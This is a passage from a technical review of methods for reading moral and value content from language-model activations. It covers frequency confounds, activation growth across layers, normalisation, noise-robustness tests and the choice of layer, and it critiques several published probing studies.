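A researcher can also regress frequency out by fitting a line that predicts the score from log frequency and keeping only the residuals. In a similar test, Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a model that predicted human ratings of word similarity from cosines. The explained variance rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so they concluded that a linear correction can't solve the problem. With moral scores, the regression will also remove part of the moral difference if grave wrongs really do have rarer names than petty ones. Fitting the line on morally neutral texts and then applying it to the moral ones would reduce this risk.

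For the frequency of the predicted word, the researcher can remove $d$ from the moral direction:

$$v' = v - \frac{v^\top d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

The new score does not depend on $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues did not use $d$ in this way, but they showed that it affects what models predict. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eliminated a net 14% of its errors on school mathematics problems, while matching changes along a random direction brought no such gain. However, removing $d$ corrects only for how common the expected word is, so the score can still depend on which word it is.

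Wu and colleagues remove much more. They rank directions in activation space by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them and keep only the middle of the ranking, because the two ends mostly encode common tokens. Keeping half the directions raised average scores on a benchmark of search, classification and similarity tasks by 3% to 14%. But the discarded half might hold moral content, so a researcher would need to check that the remaining directions still separate moral from immoral texts.

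If every prompt ends with the same token, the last activation always belongs to that token, so its identity can't separate the groups. Liga and colleagues built 227 pairs of short phrases. The two phrases in each pair have the same number of tokens and differ in only one to three of them. Each prompt ended in either "is morally" or "is". These controls do not by themselves make the changed words equally common.

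A researcher can end up measuring the shared ending itself. Many of the internal features that Liga and colleagues first identified by comparing moral with neutral prompts turned out to respond mainly to the word "morally". Ending the prompts with a full stop avoids this, but in some models the first full stop carries massive activations.

Prompts with the same ending can also differ in their likely next words. After "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", the likely continuations include "justified" and "wrong", so a last-layer score will largely reflect which word the model is about to produce. That is closer to a moral attitude than a preference for "the" over a comma is. But it gives nearly the same information as the model's answer, and researchers turned to activations because they did not trust the answers.

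## Activation size and comparisons between layers or models

Activations get longer from layer to layer, and longer activations give larger moral scores whatever the texts are about. This can mislead a researcher who, to avoid using the last layer, computes a score at every layer and picks the one where good and bad acts lie furthest apart. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since one model's activations can be much longer than another's.

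### Why activations grow with depth

In most current models, each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the equations for Qwen2.5, which in shortened form are

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{block}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big)$$

Nothing rescales $h$ itself until the end of the model. When a block adds an update $\Delta$, the squared length becomes

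$$\lVert h + \Delta \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h^\top\Delta + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

If the update is roughly perpendicular to the stream, the middle term is small and the stream gets longer. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks, so if the starting vector and all the updates had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, the final length would be $\sqrt{65}$, or about 8. The stream shrinks only when an update points far enough against it, as the late updates that cancel massive activations do. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses this growth to justify its proof's assumption that activations stay well away from zero after the first block.

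Activations grow by different amounts in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that they became 4.3 times longer in GPT-2 small, 1.5 times longer in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 times longer in Qwen3-8B over the layers it analysed. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the root mean square (RMS) of the coordinates in OLMo-2 1B, which is the activation's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The RMS rose from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, and to 1.66 in the last layer.

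Some designers try to limit the growth because the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so late blocks can contribute little. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two such designs. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies each block's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$ at layer $\ell$, and Peri-Norm normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream.

Projection scores and the Euclidean distances between activations grow in proportion to activation length, while cosines stay the same. If activations are eight times as long but arranged in the same way, the gap between praised and condemned acts is eight times as wide. Cosines are still hard to compare between layers because the shared mean makes up more of the activation in some layers than in others.

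The final normalisation removes the growth before the model computes its predictions. Qwen2.5 uses RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

The vectors $h$ and $8h$ give the same result and therefore the same next-token probabilities. A projection score computed before this step could be eight times larger for $8h$ than for $h$, even though the model's predictions are the same.

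Activation length usually matters less within a single layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 40 prompts each and found that activations differed mainly in direction and very little in length.

### Where personas separate

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that encode ethical views, political views and personality traits. They used 14 datasets of short statements that a language model had written and labelled. Five covered ethical theories such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism, four covered political views, and five covered the Big Five personality traits. Each dataset had 300 statements that fit the persona and 300 that did not. For conscientiousness, "I try my hardest to complete tasks efficiently and accurately"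 fits and "I am often late for meetings and deadlines" does not.

The researchers ran the statements through instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Granite-7B and Mistral-7B and kept the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers. They reduced the activations to principal components, then measured how far apart the two groups were. They concluded that personas differ strongly only in the last third of the layers, and that Llama 3 separates them best.

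One of their four measures, the Euclidean distance between the centres of the groups, depends on the size of the activations. The other three do not. The silhouette score, for instance, compares a text's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

It is close to 1 for well-separated groups and 0 for overlapping ones. Multiplying all the distances by 74 would not change it.

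The Calinski–Harabasz score, another of the three, makes it possible to split the growth in distance into two parts. For two groups of equal size with $n$ texts in total, it is

$$CH = \frac{n\,D^2}{4\,s_w^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the group averages and $s_w$ is the spread within the groups. The square root of the ratio between two layers' scores therefore shows how much $D$ grew relative to the spread. The table applies this to the published figures for Llama 3.

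| Trait | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Growth in distance | Growth relative to spread | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.403 | 27.57 | 68× | 3.1× | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.370 | 27.47 | 74× | 2.4× | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| Openness | 0.414 | 27.60 | 67× | 2.5× | 0.602 | 0.795 |
| Extraversion | 0.382 | 27.47 | 72× | 2.5× | 0.578 | 0.788 |
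| Neuroticism | 0.378 | 27.22 | 72× | 2.3× | 0.584 | 0.796 |

For conscientiousness, the distance between the groups grew 74-fold, but the scatter within them also grew about 31-fold, so separation improved only by a factor of about 2.4. This breakdown is approximate because the study measured distances between the centres of convex hulls, not between group averages. The fourth measure, the Davies–Bouldin index, fell from 0.569 to 0.285. Lower values mean better separation, so this is also roughly a doubling.

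In Llama 3, the last layer separates the personas better than layer 1, though by far less than the distances suggest. A second method in the study supports this. It ranks each coordinate's value against a comparison group's values at the same layer, so the size of the activations has no effect. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, 39% to 60% of the statements it picked out at layer 1 fit the persona, compared with more than 99% at layer 31.

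The claim about the last third of the layers has much weaker support. It rests mainly on a plot of distances across all the layers, and growth in activation size inflates those distances. The tables of scale-free scores cover only layers 1 and 31, so they can't show whether separation peaked at layer 31, 25 or 12. A better score at layer 31 than at layer 1 is also weak evidence, since at layer 1 the last token has had little chance to take in the rest of the sentence.

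Mistral's scores contradict the claim. According to the study's appendix, the distance for conscientiousness rose 67-fold, from 0.063 to 4.25, while the silhouette score fell from 0.242 to 0.171. All 14 personas had a larger distance, a lower silhouette score and a worse Davies–Bouldin index at layer 31 than at layer 1.

At layer 31, the Llama 3 distances lie between 26.8 and 28.2 for all 14 personas, which range from agreeableness to moral nihilism to opposition to immigration. Such different content is unlikely to produce almost the same distance every time. A difference in form that runs through all the datasets, perhaps in how the sentences end, is a more likely explanation, especially since last-layer activations depend so much on the next token. Nobody has tested this. The published figures also have a standard deviation of 0.00 across nearly all sets of five runs, though five independent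 samples of 100 statements per group should vary more than that.

### What principal components do to the comparison

The study computed principal components from activations without standardising their coordinates, so a few coordinates with very large variance could determine what the components measured. If three of 4,096 coordinates have standard deviations of 15, 10 and 10, and the rest have 0.2, the first three components will follow those three coordinates and explain about 72% of the variance. Suppose a trait also separates the two groups by 1 unit in some other direction, which is five times the standard deviation of an ordinary coordinate. A linear probe would find the trait easily, but it would appear only in the fourth component, so a researcher who kept three components would miss it.

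Something like this may have happened in Granite. The distance at layer 31 was between 16 and 19 for nine of the personas (17.4 for deontology), but in the thousands or tens of thousands for the other five (27,948 for virtue ethics). The large distances more likely come from extreme values at some of the last tokens, since virtue ethics is surely not 1,600 times as distinct to the model as deontology is.

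The silhouette score did not avoid this problem. It was above 0.99 for the same five personas and between 0.59 and 0.64 for the others. A scale-free measure corrects for growth that all the coordinates share, but one huge coordinate can still dominate it. Researchers therefore have to standardise the coordinates at each layer before computing the components.

### Noise tests in a dense and a mixture-of-experts model

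Activation size can also distort measurements of how robustly a model encodes moral content. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for the six moral foundations on clean activations, then added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the test activations. The critical noise is the lowest of five values of $\sigma$ (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) at which average accuracy drops below 60%.

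Critical noise is really a measure of distance. If a text lies at distance $m$ from a probe's boundary, on the correct side, the probability that it stays there after the noise is

$$P(\text{still correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 60% when $\sigma$ is about $4m$. If all the activations double in length, $m$ doubles, and so does the noise that the probe can tolerate.

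The experiment compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE-1B-7B, which has the same number of layers and coordinates. OLMo-2 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Average critical noise was 5.0 in OLMo-2 and 2.2 in OLMoE, so moral content looked about 2.3 times as fragile in OLMoE.

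Reblitz-Richardson then scaled the noise to the RMS of each layer's activations. The averages became 10.0 for the dense model and 8.2 for OLMoE, a ratio of about 1.2, so most of OLMoE's apparent fragility came from its smaller activations. The remaining difference is uncertain because 10.0 was the highest noise level tested. The dense model's probes might have tolerated more, which would put the true ratio above 1.2.

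An earlier experiment in *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a larger gap, using a single probe to distinguish moral from neutral sentences. The probe's best accuracy was 99.0% in both models, but average critical noise was 3.81 in the dense model and 0.92 in OLMoE, a ratio of about 4.2. The paper attributes the difference to the feed-forward blocks, whose outputs varied 74 times more between texts in the dense model. It concludes that OLMoE holds moral information in an insecure form.

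That conclusion also needs the scale correction, and the figure of 74 probably overstates the difference in what the blocks contribute. In the dense model's last layer, the feed-forward output had a standard deviation of 8.8, but the companion study measured an RMS of only 1.66 for the whole activation. OLMo-2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the size of the raw output is a poor measure of its contribution.

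Scaling the noise also removed most of a difference between layers. Reblitz-Richardson reports that during OLMo-2 1B's early training, late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much unscaled noise as early ones. With scaled noise, the ratio stayed near 2, and at 8 of the 37 training checkpoints tolerance no longer increased consistently with depth. Scaling also removed an apparent trend over training. After accuracy levelled off, critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 without scaling, but went from 13.8 to 15.0 with it.

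Raw critical noise is still the right measure if the real disturbance has the same absolute size everywhere. Reblitz-Richardson suggests using it for questions about adversarial attacks or further training. Raw critical noise can't show that one layer or model encodes morality more securely than another in general.

### Normalising by layer

Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing by each layer's RMS for comparisons between layers and using raw values for comparisons within a layer. Using raw values assumes that everything being compared in the layer has the same scale, which is not always true.

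Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of a model further on fables, moral maxims such as "Stealing is wrong", or text by Darwin. The copy trained on maxims had activations about 10% smaller than the others. Its raw critical noise, calculated exactly rather than from a few fixed levels, was 2.90, compared with 4.11 for fables and 4.63 for Darwin. After scaling, the figures were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87, so the order was the same but the gap was about two-thirds smaller.

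Activation size can also differ between kinds of text in the same model. Reblitz-Richardson found that probes for moral dilemmas tolerated less noise than probes for single moral foundations (3.81 versus 5.02). The dilemmas were short narratives with smaller activations, and after scaling, both figures were at the maximum of 10.0.

Dividing by RMS also has a weakness, because RMS includes the shared mean. Suppose the mean has length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, texts typically lie 1 and 20 units from it, and good and bad acts are 0.5 and 10 units apart. The gap is half the texts' typical distance from the mean at both layers, but dividing by RMS makes it look about twice as large at the late layer.

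| Treatment of the gap | Early layer | Late layer | Late divided by early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Divided by typical length, mean included | 0.050 | 0.098 | 2.0 |
| Divided by typical distance from the mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Dividing by length leaves a twofold difference unrelated to moral content. The remaining factor of 2 in the noise tests might have a similar origin. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat that factor as real either, for the related reason that variance is spread less evenly over the coordinates in some layers than in others.

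It is therefore better to subtract the mean at each layer, standardise the coordinates, and only then estimate the moral direction. The gap between two groups of texts can be reported as

$$g_\ell = \frac{\bar s_{A,\ell} - \bar s_{B,\ell}}{s_{w,\ell}}$$

where $\bar s_{A,\ell}$ and $\bar s_{B,\ell}$ are the groups' average projection scores at layer $\ell$, and $s_{w,\ell}$ is the standard deviation of the scores within the groups. Multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves $g_\ell$ unchanged, so a researcher can compare it between layers and between models of different sizes.

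The texts used for $g_\ell$ must differ from those used to find the direction, because when there are far more coordinates than texts, some direction will nearly always separate the groups, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on new texts is scale-free too, but it often varies too little between layers to compare them. In the dense model, the probe for moral against neutral sentences was already 94% to 97% accurate in the first four layers, so later layers had little room to improve.

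## Which layers carry meaning and which prepare the next token

After putting the layers on a common scale, a researcher still has to choose which one to read. Many researchers think the early layers of a language model assemble tokens into words, the middle layers work out what the text means, and the last layers use that meaning to predict the next token. There is good evidence for this view, and if it is right, a moral score should come from the middle layers. But the best layer for moral content varies a lot with the measure used, and some of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers is an artifact of the measurement.

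The model's design gives a reason to expect some such division. The attention block in layer $\ell$ uses earlier tokens' activations from layer $\ell - 1$, so a middle-layer activation can affect the processing of every later token that attends to it. No block follows the last layer, so a token's final activation is used only to predict one next token, and training does not reward keeping any other information there.

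### The case for the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. They used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard set of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. The tasks covered classification, clustering and reranking (sorting candidate texts by relevance). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

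The comparison is slightly biased against the last layer, because it sets the best of many layers against a single fixed one. That might explain an advantage of 2 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 16.

To find out whether next-token training makes the best layer come before the last, Skean and colleagues tested image models. In four that don't predict an image piece by piece (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), the activations became steadily more useful for classifying images up to the last layer. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next word, did best in its middle layers. BERT doesn't fit this explanation well, because it fills in masked words instead of predicting text in sequence, yet its best layer also came before the last.

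Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared sentences from novels with their translations. An English sentence and its Italian translation share a meaning but few words, so whatever their activations have in common is a good candidate for meaning. The measure, called Information Imbalance, is

$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

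where $j^*(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of sentence $i$ among the $N$ English activations. The rank $r^Y$ is 1 if the Italian versions of those two sentences are also nearest neighbours, and higher if other Italian sentences lie closer. The result is near 0 if neighbours in one language are neighbours in the other, and about 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the imbalance was lowest in a group of central layers for all six language pairs. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar profiles but higher imbalance. Acevedo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama the same English text. In the middle layers, up to about the halfway point, each model's activations predicted the other's equally well. After that, DeepSeek-V3's activations predicted Llama's far better than Llama's predicted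 DeepSeek-V3's.

This measure avoids some of the problems of cosines and raw distances. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, and doubling every activation leaves the order of those distances unchanged. But a coordinate with very high variance could still determine which sentence is nearest. Acevedo and colleagues removed one source of false similarity by dropping the last two tokens of each sentence, which were always punctuation. They also found that averages over many tokens gave a much lower imbalance than the last token alone. Meaning seems to be spread over the sentence, so a moral score taken only from the last token may miss part of it.

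Translations still predicted each other better in the last layer than in the first, so Acevedo and colleagues infer that the last layer retains some of the meaning from the middle layers. The last layer prepares an English word in one case and an Italian word in the other, which makes the two sets of activations differ whether or not they still share meaning. The higher imbalance there is therefore not evidence that the meaning has been lost.

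### Reading a middle layer through the unembedding matrix

Researchers can also find out what a middle layer has prepared by skipping the layers above it. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the activation from layer $\ell$, as if the model ended there:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

(Logits are the scores that go into the softmax.)

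Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, applied this method to Llama-3-8B with the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is". For each token the model generated, they recorded the layers at which it was among the 50 most probable. Spaces and words such as "and" entered the top 50 fairly early, and the answer, "12", much later. In a separate test, linear probes could read facts such as an element's atomic number from the middle layers of Llama models with high accuracy, so the models encoded the fact well before the number became a likely next token.

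A low probability from the logit lens is ambiguous, however. The layer may lack the information, or it may store it along a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't read. Suppose a middle layer stores the verdict "wrong" along $(0, 1)$, and later layers rotate it to $(1, 0)$, where the unembedding row for "wrong" points. At the middle layer the dot product is zero, and the logit lens misses the verdict. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

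$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_\ell$ and the model's final prediction. In the example, $A_\ell$ would learn the rotation. The correction could also perform computations that the model itself only performs in later layers, making a middle layer seem closer to the final prediction than it is.

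Neither lens detects moral content well, because both show only what a layer implies about the next token. After "She found the wallet and kept it", the next token is probably a full stop or "for", and neither token shows whether the layer represents the act as theft.

### Harder to read, or gone

Timkey and van Schijndel found that late layers agreed with human similarity ratings again once the coordinates were standardised, so the meaning was present but hard to read. The same may be true in the embedding benchmark. Its clustering and reranking tasks compare texts by raw distance or cosine, which a few outlier dimensions can dominate, whereas its classification tasks train a classifier that can learn to give those dimensions less weight. Repeating the 32 tasks with standardised activations would show how much of the middle layers' advantage is due to geometry.

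The same doubt applies to one explanation of that advantage. Skean and colleagues report that Pythia compresses its input in the middle layers, and they measure compression by an entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\,\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between a prompt's token activations, and the entropy is low if a few of them dominate. As written, the formula neither centres nor rescales the activations, so a single massive one could be enough to make the entropy low. In a prompt of 100 tokens whose first activation has length 1,000 and whose others have length 10, the first contributes 1,000,000 to the sum of the eigenvalues and the other 99 together contribute 9,900. The entropy is then at most about 0.1, out of a possible 4.6, whatever the other 99 tokens contain. Since massive activations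 usually persist from the early blocks until near the end, they would produce a dip in the middle layers. They would also explain why Skean and colleagues found the dip mainly after a block's output joins the residual stream.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* shows most clearly why information that is harder to read by cosine may still be present. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of events people had lived through and prompted the models to name the emotion as the next word. At each layer, they trained linear probes for 13 emotions and separate probes for appraisals, the judgments about an event that psychologists link to emotions, such as how pleasant it was or whether someone else caused it.

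In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the emotion probes improved until layer 10 and then stayed about level. Appraisals were hard to read in the early layers and easy to read near the end. The cosines between the emotion and appraisal directions fitted psychological theory in the early layers but had fallen almost to zero by the last layer, where both emotions and appraisals could still be read. Tak and colleagues conclude that the concepts gradually decouple.

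Perpendicular directions don't make two scores independent, though. If $w$ is an emotion direction and $v$ an appraisal direction, the correlation between their scores is

$$\mathrm{corr}(w^\top h,\; v^\top h) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the cosine if the activations vary equally in all directions, but not in general. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and take $w = (1, 3)$ and $v = (3, -1)$. Their cosine is exactly 0, and their scores correlate at 0.95.

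Joyful events are mostly pleasant, so accurate probes for joy and pleasantness must give correlated scores at any layer, whatever the angle between them. A simpler explanation for the change in angle may be that the prompt requires an emotion word as the answer, so the emotion directions in the last layer probably align with the unembedding rows for words such as "joy" and "guilt". The appraisal directions have no such words to align with.

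Some of the decline in late layers does look real. Lei and Cooper trained linear probes to read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) after two kinds of prompt. One kind stopped just before the answer, as in "The group of Mg is". The other asked a question, such as "What is the group of Mg?", where the next word is usually something like "The". In the later layers, the probes did much worse on the questions. They also did worse when the prompt asked for the atomic number and the probe had to recover the group. Larger models kept more of the unneeded information. Geometry is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because a trained probe can discount outlier dimensions and the same layers did well when the answer came next.

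Late layers seem to keep content if the next token depends on it and lose some of it otherwise. When a prompt ends in "is morally", a verdict should stay readable through the last layer, but at the full stop after a forum post it might not. Content lost from the late layers is still available to the model, because later tokens can attend to the middle-layer activations where it remains.

### Where moral and value content peaks

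Yu and colleagues studied moral foundations with two measures, which give different best layers. The main one is a projection score. They started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios, had GPT-5 mini write more and had human experts check them. They ended up with 216 to 242 scenarios for each of the five foundations and for a control category of social norms, such as breaches of etiquette. At every layer $\ell$, they took the difference between the mean last-token activations for a foundation and for the social norms as a direction $v_\ell$.

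They then used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only those with a single, confident label. They gave the model the bare text of each post and scored the post by the plain projection of its last-token activation onto $v_\ell$.

To compare the scores of posts about a foundation with those of non-moral posts, they used the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance by which one would have to shift the scores in one group to reproduce the distribution in the other. They divided it by the pooled standard deviation within the groups:

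$$\widetilde W_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The shared mean and the growth of activations with depth cancel here, but outlier dimensions can still distort the direction because the coordinates keep their original scales. Finally, Yu and colleagues excluded layers where the median moral post scored below the median non-moral post, and reported the remaining layer with the largest $\widetilde W_1$.

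In the seven base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, the best-layer values ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.59 over the five foundations. At that level, a random moral post outscores a random non-moral one about 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. This separation is real but modest, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the foundations as highly separable. When Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with each other, Loyalty and Authority were at most 0.27 apart in all 14 models, even at the most favourable layer.

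By this measure, moral content is clearest in the late layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, separation for all five foundations grew steadily from the early layers and peaked at the end. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had the same pattern for four of the five. The pattern was less regular in other models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the groups were in the wrong order in a third of the layers, compared with 4% after instruction tuning, and the larger Qwen2.5 models had many reversals in their middle layers.

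The other measure uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild an activation as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues found the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to the moral direction and averaged those cosines. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average peaked at layer 19 in the base model and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was high at layer 3, dipped, and peaked at layer 23. In Qwen3-30B, it stayed low until a sharp rise at layer 39 of 48.

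For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer is in the middle or at the end, depending on the measure. The cosine is high if the moral direction lines up with features that the autoencoder learned at that layer, so it depends partly on the autoencoder. The autoencoders for the base and instruction-tuned models came from different sources. The projection separates groups of posts by anything that differs between them along the moral direction, which in the last layers includes the words likely to come next.

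*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* used a third measure. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as Kantian duty and utilitarianism, for each step of a model's written moral reasoning. Linear probes then predicted this mixture from the activation at the end of the step. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted mixture and GPT-OSS-120B's, so lower is better.

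Divergence was lowest at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B (0.123) and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B (0.137), counting the output of the embedding table as a layer. A baseline that always predicted the average mixture for each step scored 0.159 and 0.165, respectively. The paper suggests that Llama may encode moral reasoning close to its output, while Qwen establishes it early.

The contrast is much weaker than it appears from the two layer numbers. In Llama, 26 layers came within 0.005 of the best one, and layer 50 scored 0.1241 against 0.1234 for layer 63. In Qwen, 14 layers came within 0.005, and layer 1 already achieved about 60% of the improvement over the baseline. Qwen's late layers were hardly measured, because 23 probes from layer 57 onwards failed, with divergences above 1 and as high as 11.77. The paper attributes this to unstable training and draws no conclusions from those layers,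 so layer 17 is the best only among the 58 layers where training worked.

Activation size may have caused the failures. The study trained every probe with the Adam optimiser and a step size of 0.001. At the start of training, Adam changes each weight by about the step size, so one update can change a probe's output by up to 0.001 times the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For 8,192 coordinates, that is about 0.8 if their typical size is 0.1, but about 41 if it is 5, and training can then overshoot badly. Standardising the activations before training would be an easy test of this explanation.

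In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six models. GPT-4o rated every word in a set of short passages for its relevance to a value, on a scale from 0 to 6, and linear probes predicted the ratings at each layer. The correlation between predictions and ratings rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, then fell or fluctuated. The researchers mostly selected layers near the middle, except in Gemma-2-9B, where they chose layer 8 of 42.

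These probes read the output of each feed-forward block, not the residual stream. A late decline therefore shows that the late blocks add less information about values, but the residual stream may still carry everything that earlier blocks added. The study also penalised large probe weights equally at all layers, which puts probes at a disadvantage in layers with small activations, where they need larger weights. This could make early layers look worse than they are, but it is unlikely to explain a late decline.

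| Study | Model | Measure | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | separation of projection scores | at the end, for four of five foundations |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | cosine with autoencoder features | 15 of 32 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | cosine with autoencoder features | 39 of 48 |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* | Llama-3.3-70B | divergence of probe predictions | 63 of 81 |
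| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* | Qwen2.5-72B | divergence of probe predictions | 17 of 81 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | correlation, feed-forward outputs | 14 of 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | correlation, feed-forward outputs | 25 of 36 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | correlation, feed-forward outputs | 8 of 42 |
| Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | accuracy of emotion probes | 10 of 16, then level |

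The best layers range from a fifth of the way up the model to the end. Some of this variation must come from the models, since Zhang and colleagues used one method throughout and still found large differences between them. But changing only the measure moved the best layer from the middle to the end of a single Llama model, so the best layer in one study is a poor guide for another study that measures something else. The persona study's evidence for the last third of the layers is weaker than any of these results, because it relies on distances that grow with activation size.

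### Value vectors that decode to words

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) built directions for ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence. They had GPT-4o write pairs of texts with the same setting, one expressing the value and one its opposite, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. As a check, they decoded the directions from layer 31 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each. This is much like applying the logit lens to a direction instead of an activation.

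The achievement list includes "perseverance", "persistence" and "Congratulations", and the hedonism list includes "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet". Jin and colleagues take this as strong support for their directions. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so several near-synonyms would not appear in a top ten by chance.

A direction's high score for "perseverance" means only that moving the final activation along that direction makes "perseverance" a more likely next word. A story about someone who keeps trying is likely to continue with words about persistence, so a classifier trained on the model's late layers could use those expected words to distinguish it from a story about someone who gives up.

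Some of the token lists fit preparation for the next token better than an encoded value. The list for achievement includes "ersistence" and "ERSIST", which are useful mainly for spelling one word. The list for benevolence has several forms of "volunteer", along with "VOL", "ovol" and ".vol", which share letters with "volunteer" but have nothing to do with kindness. We wouldn't expect a direction for benevolence itself to rank ".vol" above "generous". The list for power is mostly noise, with "politician" next to "ApiController" and "however", but this isn't evidence against an encoded value, since a direction can separate two groups of texts without pointing towards any particular word.

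A model's readiness to say "perseverance" can differ from how much it values perseverance. The word is a likely continuation of "Grandfather was sick of lectures about", even though the phrase doesn't present perseverance as good. And a model that has to answer A or B could choose the persistent option every time, even though "perseverance" is an unlikely next token because only "A" and "B" are likely.

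To separate the two, a researcher could collect the unembedding rows for the obvious value words, remove from the direction everything that lies in their span, and see whether the remainder still classifies new texts:

$$v' = v - P\,v$$

$P$ is the projection onto the span of those rows. If accuracy drops sharply, the direction mostly tracked how likely the model was to produce those words. If accuracy stays high in the last layer, the result is still unclear, because what remains may reflect other likely next words. The test is more informative in a middle layer, or on texts that all end where grammar determines the next word.

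Jin and colleagues seem to hold a similar view of the late layers. When they changed activations to influence the model's answers, they left out the last five layers because changes there made the text less fluent. They assume these layers still contain information about the value but no longer process it and only organise the output words.

### Choosing a layer

Some researchers discard the last fifth of a model's layers before looking at any results, reasoning that late layers deal with specific tokens and not with abstract concepts. This rule is simple, and it prevents researchers from choosing a late layer just because it gives the answer they want. But the cut-off is arbitrary. It would keep layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B by one layer, and it would remove layer 39 of 48 in Qwen3-30B along with the peak projection scores in several of Yu and colleagues' models. Researchers who never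 examine the late layers also can't find out whether standardising would have restored them.

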